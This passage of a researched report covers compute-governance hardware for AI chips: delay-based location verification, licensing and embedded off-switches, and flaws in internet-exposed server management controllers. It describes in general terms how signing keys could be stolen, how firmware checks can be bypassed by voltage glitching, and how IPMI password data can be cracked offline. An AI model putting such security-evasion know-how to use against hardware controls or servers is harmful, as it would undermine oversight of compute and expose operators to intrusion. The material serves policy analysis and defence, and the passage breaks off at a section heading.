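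A straight radio link could in theory cut the round trip to about 9 milliseconds, which would let the chip in Shanghai pass. Using the free-space speed would prevent this, but the chip that really is in Tokyo would also fail. A landmark in Tokyo would work better, because a chip in the same city could reply within a millisecond or two and pass at either speed.

### The landmark network

A landmark can show that a chip is outside every restricted country only if the circle of the chip's possible locations doesn't overlap any of them. South America is far from both China and Russia, so even a slow reply can be enough, and a few landmarks could cover the continent. In East Asia, each large city may need its own landmark.

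Attackers can also target the landmarks. IAPS cites an experiment in which false readings from a third of the landmarks shifted the calculated location by about 700 kilometres. *BFT-PoLoc* uses signed measurements and statistical methods designed to tolerate some landmarks that report false readings. Placing landmarks inside a restricted country would improve accuracy there, but that country's government could get physical access to them.

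Estimates of the cost vary widely. In 2024 IAPS expected that several dozen landmarks would be enough and the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million to develop the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. That yearly range matches Transformer's account of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even $12.5 million is small compared with the profits of the largest chip makers.

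### Stolen keys

The method works only if the signing key stays inside the chip. If an operator extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can sign for a chip that is now in Shenzhen, and the signal delay will be consistent with the chip being in Singapore. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting this key the main security issue.

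The attacks on Intel and AMD processors showed that physical access can be enough to steal such a key. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Mulligan that NVIDIA's key is very small and difficult to remove. Since each chip has its own key, someone moving 4,608 accelerators would need to steal 4,608 keys, unless they found a flaw that exposed many at once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* similarly argues that imperfect checks would still deter large smuggling projects, because smugglers would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

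Another approach identifies the chip by its physical quirks. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a method in which different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach it, and that order serves as a fingerprint. The landmark sends a random number that changes the race each time, so an earlier answer can't be reused.

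On 24 rented H200 GPUs, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent. If the single-run error rate held for a cluster of 4,608 GPUs, each round would misidentify about 55. The error rate would probably be higher, because there would be more similar chips to confuse.

Timing is a bigger difficulty because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator who made it 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. The manufacturer would also have to record each chip's fingerprints before selling it. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not established whether the fingerprints stay stable over a chip's life or whether an attacker could simulate them.

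### Chips that do not answer

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. An overseer with a register of exported chips would notice that a diverted chip never reported from its declared destination, but would not know where it had gone.

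A chip may also fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as a hardware fault or a firewall (a filter that blocks unwanted network traffic). For doubtful cases, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking the owner to deliver particular chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sent the chips abroad would struggle to meet the deadline.

Inspectors could visit instead, but they can be deceived too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to use non-working replicas with copied labels as stand-ins for servers already smuggled to China. Inspectors could have exposed such replicas by asking each machine to sign a nonce, which a replica cannot do.

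Some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, and trade associations have cited them when objecting to compulsory location checks. CAIS Action Fund replies that the proposed Chip Security Act would also accept on-site audits, or certificates from a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips. These alternatives would need to be as strict as the remote check, or a smuggler could avoid the remote check by disconnecting the chips from the internet.

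### Privacy and new connections

The exchange reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about what it is computing. Supporters consider this a major advantage, and CAIS Action Fund argues that the power and temperature readings companies already collect are more revealing. That is probably true, since ordinary telemetry can show when a company is training a large model. But operators can usually choose who receives their telemetry, and would have less choice about a compulsory location check.

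Repeated checks would also show where a company was building up its computing capacity. Adding landmarks would make the locations more precise and so reveal more.

The check also requires the owner to let outside traffic through the data centre's firewall. In the seven-step design, the chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, which gives the chip's address to others so they can send their own challenges. The owner could accept this traffic only from the landmarks' addresses, but an attacker who took over a landmark could still use it to look for flaws in the software that answers the challenges.

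## Remote licensing and disabling of chips

A location check can show that a chip may be in the wrong country, but it does not stop anyone from using the chip there. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want chips that work only with permission. Opponents often call this a "kill switch", a term that covers three different powers.

Operators routinely cut the power to their own servers through their management controllers, and nobody in the dispute objects to this.

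A chip licence is a permission that the chip needs to keep running. Someone outside the data centre renews it with a signed message, and if the licence expires without renewal, the chip stops or slows down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites a similar existing product, Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of Intel's server processors. A licence that controls a whole AI accelerator is still only a proposal.

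A disabling command is a message that a manufacturer or government could send to switch off a chip it does not own. NVIDIA denies that its GPUs have such a function. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software cannot disable GPUs or change how they behave.

A disabling command would work badly against smugglers, because they could block the message before it reached the chip. It would also expose honest operators with connected data centres to false commands. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude that the only reliable way to disable a chip remotely is to give it a permission that expires.

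### How a licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a licensing scheme that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. A regulator signs each licence, a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 5.8 days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

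1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature and its own identity number. The licence number must also be higher than any it has used before, which prevents the owner from using a licence twice.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number and adds the cycles to its allowance. If there is no valid licence, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
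4. The chip subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero it stops and returns to the first step.

The chip does not need an internet connection for any of this. An owner could email the identity numbers to the regulator and load several licences in advance. Owners might hoard licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests the regulator could issue more only after receiving attested proof that a chip has used its old ones.

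Counting clock cycles does not distinguish between types of work. A chip could instead measure its arithmetic operations, its energy use or the data it exchanges with other chips, which would let a regulator target large training runs more precisely. Petrie preferred clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to turn chips on or off.

The scheme has some practical drawbacks. A chip loses the rest of its current licence when it is powered off, so switching off a server to clear a fault wastes a licence on every chip in it. The safest place to record used licences is in fuses, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last about 19 months with licences of 5.8 days. Larger licences would make the fuses last longer, but a chip could also run for longer after the regulator refused to renew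 its licence.

### Stopping, slowing down or reporting

Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of shutting down completely. That might let an owner run tests and recover data, but it would make training a large model impractically slow.

The chip could also keep running after a missed renewal, which the licensing authority would treat as a warning. The authority would learn which chips had stopped requesting licences and could investigate, and a broken licence server would not interrupt anyone's work. An overseer who mainly wants information may therefore need only a reporting requirement. However, a smuggler could keep using the chip during the investigation.

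### A licence server fails for five days

Suppose that 10,000 chips have 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and that the server issuing renewals goes down for 5 days. About 333 licences expire each day. If the chips renew only at expiry, the number that stop before the server returns is

$$10{,}000\times\frac{5}{30}\approx1{,}667$$

If they renew 10 days early, with each renewal adding 30 days to the time left, none of them stop. Even the first chip to miss its renewal still has 10 days left. More generally, if $N$ chips with licences of $L$ days renew $e$ days early, an outage of $D$ days stops

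$$N\times\frac{\max(0,\,D-e)}{L}$$

chips. A 12-day outage would therefore stop about 667.

If all 10,000 chips are training one model and renew only at expiry, a licence expires about every 4 minutes, and the first expiry during an outage could halt the whole job. The operator could instead give every chip the same expiry date. A 5-day outage would then have a one-in-six chance of including that date, but if it did, all 10,000 chips would stop.

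Early renewal also weakens the authority's control, because a chip can run for longer after the authority decides to cut it off. At that point, the chip has at most 30 days left if it renews at expiry, but between 10 and 40 days if it renews 10 days early.

Restarts are also a problem if a chip loses its allowance when the power goes off. At the failure rate in Lablup's cluster, 10,000 GPUs would have about 31 failures during a 5-day outage of the licence server. If each failure forced an eight-GPU server to power off and on again, about 250 chips would need new licences during the outage. Storing spare licences on the chips would solve this, but only in designs that accept a licence issued in advance.

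### Off-switches in the chip's circuits

Firmware licensing depends on the chip refusing to run firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. Petrie and Aarne describe a common way to bypass the signature check, which is to install altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check. If the chip has no protection against this, the altered firmware can pass.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate locks into the chip to make such attacks harder. Each lock, called a security block, controls a small but necessary operation, such as routing data or performing some of the chip's additions. A block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a nonce, which the owner sends to the licensing authority, and the authority returns a signed licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance,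 which then falls with each operation. If the allowance reaches zero, that part of the chip stops and the chip's results become useless.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. But the blocks have to be part of the chip's design, so nobody can add them to existing H100s.

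Each licence is issued for a fresh nonce, so the owner cannot store spares for use after a restart. Petrie suggests licences lasting several days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. In an emergency, people could send the nonces and licences by satellite or carry them on a storage device.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would do more than start and stop a chip. Petrie and Aarne propose sealing a guarantee processor in an enclosure with the accelerator. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could inspect or block them. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the proposal.

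The processor could enforce rules set by the chip's owner alone or by a group of states. One rule might cap the total computation used to train a model, and another might require a licence only for very large training runs. Processors in different enclosures could exchange encrypted records and add up the computation for a model trained on thousands of chips. They could then report only that the total was below the limit. The owner could also leave enforcement off and use the processor only to prove claims like this.

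To keep the rules current, the processor could require regular updates, for example every three months, and block the chip until the owner installed them. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a chip could keep some basic permissions even without a licence, such as permission to work in a small cluster or to run models that the authorities had already approved. This would limit the authorities' power over owners, but mistakes in the basic permissions would be hard to correct, since an owner who benefited from a mistake could refuse the update.

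Opening the enclosure would set off a mechanism that erases the chip's keys and could also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Even a perfect guarantee processor could not detect how people use a result. Searching a program for security flaws looks the same on the chip whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer might also evade a size limit by combining several smaller models into a large system, though this would probably perform worse than a single large model.

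### The boot lock and the Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters about plans for a bill to track exported chips and to prevent chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Reuters reported that this boot lock would be technically more complex than location checks. A lock that worked only at startup would not affect a running chip until its next restart.

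Congress has pursued location tracking but not the boot lock. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced three days after Reuters published the interview, would have required location verification. The Commerce Department would only have had to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, though it could have required such methods later.

Later drafts moved further away from disabling chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, noted in March that the committee's version barred required mechanisms from affecting how chips work. In June, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) stated that it did not direct the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as kill switches and geofencing (restricting where a chip can work). The amendment does not ban these mechanisms, because it leaves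 the department's other enforcement powers intact. Negotiators added the act to the defence bill with only minimal changes, according to Eastland, but the bill's final text was not yet public in early December.

### Feasibility and development times

Ansari's April 2026 study rated these mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, requiring research, and speculative. None of them was deployable now.

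| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Published development time |
|---|---|---|
| Licences built on existing chip security | Near-term; resisting highly capable attackers requires research | 3 months for a firmware prototype, 6 for a sturdier version (Petrie) |
| Off-switches in the chip's circuits | Requires research | 2 to 4 years for hardware-based licensing in new chips (Petrie) |
| Guarantee processor built into the accelerator | Requires research | 1 to 4 years to add to all leading designs (Petrie and Aarne) |
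| Remote disabling if a licence is not renewed | Requires research; politically speculative | None given |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative | None given |

The firmware estimates are rough, because Petrie had no access to the private details of any chip. NVIDIA's public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, but only NVIDIA can sign firmware for it. In 2021 the company limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs, which Petrie considers harder than licensing because the chip had to recognise the type of work.

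Older chips would delay the effect of licensing even after a mechanism has been designed. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that older chips stay useful for advanced AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. A licensing law passed in 2027 might therefore have little effect on the largest training runs until the 2030s, unless it also covered existing chips through firmware updates.

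### The case for enforceable limits

Supporters want chips that enforce a limit directly because punishment does not deter everyone. A smuggler in an uncooperative country may have little to fear from an American court. A chip that needs a new licence every month would lose most of its value for that smuggler, even if nobody found it.

Licences could also let governments slow AI development quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes them as a pause button that would work on chips already sold. If a new model turned out to have dangerous abilities, governments could stop renewing licences for the largest training runs without having to find and seize the hardware.

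Most supporters do not expect such locks to be unbreakable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that would deactivate a chip moved to an unauthorised place, but as a supplement to export controls, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. Petrie adds the commercial argument that governments might let manufacturers sell licensed chips to customers who cannot buy them now.

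### NVIDIA's objection and China's questions

In August 2025, NVIDIA rejected built-in kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because one weakness could compromise a whole system, and noted that its GPUs are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. NVIDIA accepts remote features that users choose and control, such as optional monitoring software, but regards a hardware switch as a flaw that the owner cannot remove.

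The company's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the government could obtain a stored copy of each chip's key and listen in. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an AT&T researcher revealed a major flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center fears that attackers could similarly use a mechanism for disabling chips against hospitals and other essential services.

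NVIDIA published its statement shortly after Chinese regulators summoned its executives. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulators were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market under US export rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China also demanded documents about an alleged backdoor. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, this backdoor could supposedly act as a remote kill switch. NVIDIA denied that any such function existed. tportal's *Nvidia odbacila kineske optužbe o 'kill switchu' u AI čipovima* mentions no technical evidence for the allegation.

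The denial is hard for China to verify, because attestation only compares a chip's firmware with versions that NVIDIA approved. A US law requiring a lock would make China's suspicion true of future chips. NVIDIA therefore has a commercial reason to oppose such a law, but its security argument may still be right.

### What a thief could do with the keys

NVIDIA's security argument is strongest against a disabling command. If every chip obeyed a stop message signed with a single key, anyone who stole that key could switch off every chip that received the message.

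Someone who stole a licensing key could issue free licences, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme but keep chips running. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or block renewals until the licences expired. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a single theft.

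Petrie's main embedded design also stores no secrets on the chip, because a block needs only the authority's public key to check a licence. In some of the alternative designs, each block shares a different secret with the authority, in case public-key cryptography fails. Extracting one block's secret would not unlock the others, but the authority would need a copy of every secret, and anyone who stole those copies could forge licences for all the blocks that use them.

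A thief able to forge licences could disable chips that use the 2024 firmware design. A chip rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last, so after accepting a forged licence with the highest possible number, it would reject every genuine one and stop when its allowance ran out. The thief would have to load a separate forged licence onto each chip, perhaps through hacked management controllers. The main embedded design avoids this because it uses nonces instead of licence numbers.

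Compulsory updates create a more general risk. Someone who stole enough of a flexHEG's update keys could sign faulty firmware or new rules that block all work, and honest owners might install them to meet the three-month deadline. Anyone who stole NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could already make malicious firmware look genuine, but operators today can usually wait before installing an update.

| Design | Effect of stolen signing keys | Other ways to stop many chips |
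|---|---|---|
| Disabling command | Thief can switch off every chip that receives it | None needed |
| Firmware licence with numbering | Free licences; chips can be disabled one by one | Destroy the keys or block renewals |
| Embedded off-switch with nonces | Free licences | Destroy the keys or block renewals |
| FlexHEG with compulsory updates | Harmful rules or firmware, if the thief has enough keys | Block licences or updates |

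Requiring several signatures to renew a licence makes it harder to misuse stolen keys but can make outages more likely. Suppose three regulators each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being unable to sign on a given day. If a renewal needs all three signatures, it fails about 3 per cent of the time. If any two are enough, it fails about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a thief still needs two keys.

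Safeguards against theft and hacking do not protect owners from an authority that uses its own keys to cut them off. If the United States alone signed the licences, it could shut down a foreign data centre during a trade dispute by refusing to renew its licences. Ansari considers this concentration of power the main obstacle to remote disabling. Sharing the decision among several states would reduce the risk, but governments would first have to agree on who gets a key and how many keyholders must sign.

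## Weaknesses found in network-exposed management controllers

An intruder who gets into a server's management controller can cut the server's power, change what it boots from or install firmware. These controllers are already in use, whereas the theft of a licensing key is a future danger because no government yet requires AI chips to have licences. Operators should keep management controllers on private networks, but in 2026 two teams of security researchers found tens of thousands that anyone on the internet could contact. One of the teams also found new ways to get in without a password.

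### A password leak built into IPMI

Much of the problem comes from IPMI 2.0, the older management protocol. When someone starts to log in, the controller sends a code computed from the account's password and values the client already has. The code lets an administrator confirm that they have reached the right machine, but the controller sends it before the client has authenticated.

Anyone who receives the code can use it to check password guesses on their own computer. The controller therefore cannot lock the account after too many wrong attempts, and its log shows no failed logins.

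The security researcher Dan Farmer published this defect in 2013. Dell's *Data Domain* calls it inherent in the IPMI 2.0 specification, offers no patch, and advises turning off IPMI over the network. A controller that stopped sending the code would no longer follow the standard, and ordinary IPMI programs could not log in to it. Supermicro tried to stop the leak by building a fixed password into its software. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, that password then became another way to break in.

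The same design requires controllers to store passwords in a form they can recover. A website normally keeps only a one-way hash of each password, which is enough to check a login, but an IPMI controller needs the password itself to compute the code. Moore found that Lenovo protects the stored passwords with a key unique to each board, while Supermicro used one key for all its controllers of a given type. A thief who obtained that key could decrypt passwords taken from any of those controllers.

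### Lava's count of exposed controllers

In July 2026 the Israeli security company Lava reported finding 36,872 controllers that answered IPMI requests from the public internet. Its researchers found them on 6 May using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The Hacker News reports that more than 14,000 were in the United States, with many of the rest in Germany, China, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Two-thirds of the controllers (24,650) released password-derived data before login.

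A long random password would still be impractical to guess, but Lava judged that about a third of the codes it collected came from passwords that were on public lists or followed a predictable factory format. On 2,340 controllers, a named account such as "root" had a password from a public list. On another 6,240, the response for an empty user name matched a weak password.

Unique factory passwords gave limited protection. Supermicro, which made most of the controllers in Lava's data, puts a sticker with a different password on each server, but the passwords all follow a published format. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* reports that eight GPUs could try every possible password in an estimated one hour. HPE's factory passwords are shorter, and Lava's eight-GPU server took 32 seconds to crack each one.

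Lava also tested two servers at a US company that rents out whole GPU servers and allows outsiders to test its internet-facing systems. Both had current Supermicro boards and still used their factory passwords. The researchers recovered the passwords but did not log in. They told the company the same day, and it closed the exposure. These servers show that this mistake can happen on new equipment at a company whose business is AI hardware, but two are too few to show how common it is among GPU rental companies.

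Supermicro accepted that such an attack was plausible and said it would consider longer passwords for future hardware. It also repeated its advice that customers change the factory password when they set up a server.

BTW Media points out that Lava counted addresses at one moment, not data centres, servers or customers. Some may also have been decoys, computers that researchers and companies set up to attract intruders and record what they do.

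### Moore's scans

In a larger study, Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, tried to identify the decoys. Moore presented the study in August 2026 at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas.

The team ran 79 searches for particular kinds of management device, mostly by the wording of their login pages or certificates, and found 170,869 addresses. A scanning program then tried 63 network ports at each address and sent a few IPMI requests that need no login. It used 148 rules to identify the manufacturer and type of each device that replied.

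Of the 126,151 addresses that replied, 83,659 were management controllers. The others included devices for remotely accessing serial consoles and switching power sockets. The program classed 27,796 of the addresses that replied, or 22 per cent, as decoys. It looked for nine signs of a decoy, such as an unusually large number of open ports or the features of two manufacturers' controllers at the same address. It recorded each decoy it recognised and ran no further tests on it.

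The team ran the same tests on an anonymised sample of 130,448 devices inside corporate networks. According to Network World, the sample came from runZero's customers. These organisations pay to have their networks checked, so the sample may not represent companies in general or AI data centres.

| Measure | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open without credentials through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
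| Open without credentials once the new flaws are counted | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Released password-derived data before login | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

Compared with the second row, the third adds flaws that Moore's team had just discovered. The devices already had these flaws, and an attacker could have discovered them earlier.

The total for the public internet includes the decoys, which the team never tested. Without them, the share open to an intruder would be about 29 per cent, almost the same as in the internal sample. A private network therefore reduces the number of people who can reach a controller, but its controllers are no better protected from an intruder who gets in.

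The older flaws were more common on internal networks than on the public internet. Moore attributes this to survivor bias, since a badly protected controller on the public internet is unlikely to last long before someone attacks it or takes it offline.

The number of exposed controllers has probably fallen since the first surveys. In 2013, HD Moore counted around 300,000 servers at risk (Dark Reading, *Researcher HD Moore so far has discovered around 300,000 servers online*), more than three times the number of controllers in the 2026 scan. But an academic survey in 2013 found only about 100,000, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

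Some owners do not know that their controllers are exposed. When a server and its controller share a network port, the controller may request its own address after its settings reset, and it will accept one from whatever network the port is on. If that network is public, the controller becomes reachable from the internet even though no one chose to expose it.

### Differing figures in the press

News reports of this research give several other sets of numbers. Network World reports that the share of easily exploitable devices rises from about 8 to 21 per cent on the internet, and from roughly 12 per cent to one in three on internal networks. These figures match Moore's DEF CON slides, which also count default and weak passwords. The table above uses the Black Hat slides, which exclude passwords and give the underlying counts.

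TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that 54 per cent of 86,000 exposed controllers had at least one of the flaws. This measure is broader because it includes many flaws that can be exploited only after logging in. The Black Hat slides give the number of internet hosts that answer IPMI as 40,634 in one place and 50,945 in another. The rise in exposure is much larger than these discrepancies, but the decimal places in the percentages mean little.

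### The kinds of flaw

Moore's team confirmed 123 findings in products from 31 manufacturers. It rated nine as critical, 14 as high and the other 100 as medium, low or informational. It drafted 35 advisories (formal notices of a flaw) for eight manufacturers. Most of the findings help only an intruder who already has an account. But the team also found four sequences of flaws, in three manufacturers' software, that let an intruder without an account gain administrator rights.

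Several of the most serious flaws are mistakes in how controllers track logins. An IPMI login follows a fixed sequence of steps, each of which should depend on the one before. Some controllers accept a step out of order and then check it against leftover or built-in data instead of the account's password. Others confuse two sessions, which lets someone with a limited account gain administrator rights.

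Some controllers set up a session with the administrator's computer in which all commands are supposed to be encrypted and authenticated, but still accept commands that are neither. Moore found this flaw in three separately written programs. The encryption protects the administrator's messages from eavesdroppers, but it does not stop an intruder from adding a command to the session.

Manufacturers also build secrets into firmware that is identical on every unit, so anyone who extracts a secret from one copy can use it on all of them. One Huawei product had a default key with full administrator rights, and resetting the administrator's password did not remove it. On the public internet, 13,669 devices used a private encryption key that anyone could find in published firmware.

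Other flaws arise when a controller does not properly check files and messages. Some controllers restore a saved configuration without verifying who made it, so an intruder with an administrator account can install a program that runs every time the controller starts. An intruder can run code on others by sending an oversized message, in some cases without logging in.

Redfish avoids IPMI's password leak but has other flaws. Moore describes five in manufacturers' Redfish and web software, one of which an attacker can exploit without logging in. Redfish also answered on 84,765 of the internet addresses, about twice as many as IPMI. An operator who turns IPMI off removes most of the flaws described in this research, but still has to keep outsiders away from the controller.

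### The use of AI models in the search

Moore's team used large language models throughout the work. Between 1 July and 2 August 2026, the models processed 38 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. They wrote 161 million of these and read the rest, much of it repeatedly.

The team collected 282 versions of firmware from 40 manufacturers. Software unpacked each version and translated its machine code into something closer to source code, which the models searched for possible flaws. The team tried to disprove each suspected flaw by running the firmware, first on a simulated controller and then, where possible, on real hardware.

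Measuring how many devices had each flaw used half the tokens. Developing working attacks used 6 per cent, and unpacking and analysing the firmware used 5 per cent. Finding flaws therefore took a small share of the computation, which is worrying because an attacker can skip the measurement.

To test how reliable the models were, the team gave eight of them the same part of HPE's iLO 4 firmware and checked their answers line by line against 12 tracked issues. Six issues were found by all eight models. Two others were each found by only one model, so a team relying on any other model would have missed at least one of them. The team also recorded which models exaggerated a flaw or described a safety check that was not in the code.

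Most of the leads came to nothing, and the team wrote up 396 failed experiments. It sent four sets of deliberately malformed messages to some login systems and caused no crashes. The team also read the code and found no known flaws in the ready-made components that manufacturers include in their firmware, although another company's tools found nine candidates, seven of them for known flaws in such components.

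Moore lists five false leads. In one, the web session identifiers looked predictable but came from a hardware random-number generator. Three of the five had reached a draft advisory, and two had gone to a manufacturer, with caveats, before the team rejected them.

The live tests covered nine servers of five models from two manufacturers. The findings for the other manufacturers must come from simulation, the code or the scans, so some may be less serious than they look. At least one finding was not new. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes a flaw in Lenovo's controllers that the project came across and that already had a public identifier from 2024.

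### OpenBMC and the state of repairs

On 15 September 2026, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI. The flaws let an intruder bypass the login or give a limited account administrator privileges. According to Network World, in one case the controller falls back on a default key written into OpenBMC's code, so the intruder can log in as any user without the password.

The flaw affects several companies because OpenBMC is shared code. Network World reports that Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField network cards use it, as do Intel, Google and other large cloud companies. The GB200, whose guide suggests it also runs OpenBMC, may have the flaw too, unless NVIDIA has changed the affected code. An intruder could not exploit the flaw over the network on servers where the operator has turned IPMI off.

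In 2021 Google's researchers found a similar flaw in OpenBMC's IPMI software that let an intruder gain administrator rights while setting up a session. It received the maximum severity score of 10. According to Moore, it was the only flaw in the protocol layer that anyone had published since 2013. The code had been open for years, but few people seem to have inspected this part of it.

runZero lists eight affected product families: OpenBMC, Supermicro IPMI, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C HDM and Fujitsu. The company is publishing technical details of individual flaws only as its disclosure process with each manufacturer ends, and its notice lists no manufacturers' fixes. Individual manufacturers may have released updates of their own, but an operator could not tell from the notice which version to install.

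New firmware does not protect a controller with a weak password. Moore's team found 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations that still had their factory passwords. Of these controllers, 269 were running the last firmware version HPE released for their model.

Other manufacturers' controllers also had serious flaws that year. In April, Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) described a mistake in how Cisco's controllers handle password changes. An attacker without an account could change any user's password, including an administrator's, and then log in as that user.

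### Flaws in the controllers of AI servers

In 2023, according to Moore's slides, NVIDIA's security researchers examined AMI firmware for the kind of controller that AI servers use. Many server makers, including NVIDIA, use AMI's firmware. Working from a copy of the firmware without its source code, the team found 18 flaws and built nine working attacks.

The time a controller took to reply showed whether a user name was correct, which made IPMI's password leak easier to exploit. The controller also encrypted its list of passwords but stored the key beside it, leaving the passwords exposed. Another flaw let an intruder run code on the controller during a login attempt, before giving a valid password. NVIDIA notes that this was not difficult, because the firmware lacked protections that are standard on ordinary computers.

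The researchers then used the controller's virtual screen and keyboard to change how the server started, and gained access to its operating system without any user's password. The server was not using Secure Boot, a feature that blocks unsigned software from running at startup. The team confirmed that the controller could have turned Secure Boot off, because it could write to the memory that holds the server's startup settings.

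AMI repaired the flaws after NVIDIA reported them. The study is still evidence that control of a management controller can lead to control of the whole server, but it does not show that current machines such as the B300 have the same flaws.

The second controller, on the accelerators' own baseboard, can also have flaws, and AMD disclosed several in the MI300X's controller in February 2025. An intruder who already had privileges on it could send malformed Redfish commands that crashed its services or deleted files. That is much less serious than taking over a server without a password, but it could interrupt the management of eight accelerators at once.

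### Known attacks

In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Moore's slides describe it as the first management-controller flaw on that list. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* gives its severity as 10 out of 10, because an attacker could remotely bypass the login and take complete control.

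The security company Eclypsium discovered this flaw while following up on one it had found in 2023. *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes the earlier flaw, which let an attacker get past the login on the same firmware by falsifying part of a web request. So the first repair had not removed the whole weakness. Eclypsium had no firm evidence of which group or country was using the new flaw.

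Criminals had used management controllers before then. Moore's history includes JungleSec, a 2018 ransomware campaign that got in through them. In 2026, Lava found a ransom note on the login page of an HPE controller. According to the note, the server's data was encrypted. Nobody has confirmed this, but someone had clearly been able to change the controller's settings.

The best-documented case is iLOBleed, malware that the security company Amnpardaz reported in 2021. It infected the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controllers, probably from about 2020, and could wipe the server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed faked the installation and stayed in place.

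None of these sources reports an attack on an AI cluster through its management controllers, and nobody has published a count of such attacks. CISA's list shows that someone has exploited a flaw, but not how often or against whom. The scans show which controllers an attacker could have entered, but not whether anyone did.

It is also unclear how many of the exposed controllers belong to AI servers. Moore told the DEF CON audience that some were attached to a million dollars' worth of GPUs, but the team could match only 2,758 of 87,735 controllers to the network address of the server behind them. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that Lava separately found more than 2,000 GPU servers exposed to the internet, but these were exposed through a monitoring program, not their controllers.

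The lack of reported attacks on AI clusters is only weak evidence that there have been none. Companies may keep quiet about break-ins, and many would have trouble noticing them.

### Why these break-ins are worse than ordinary ones

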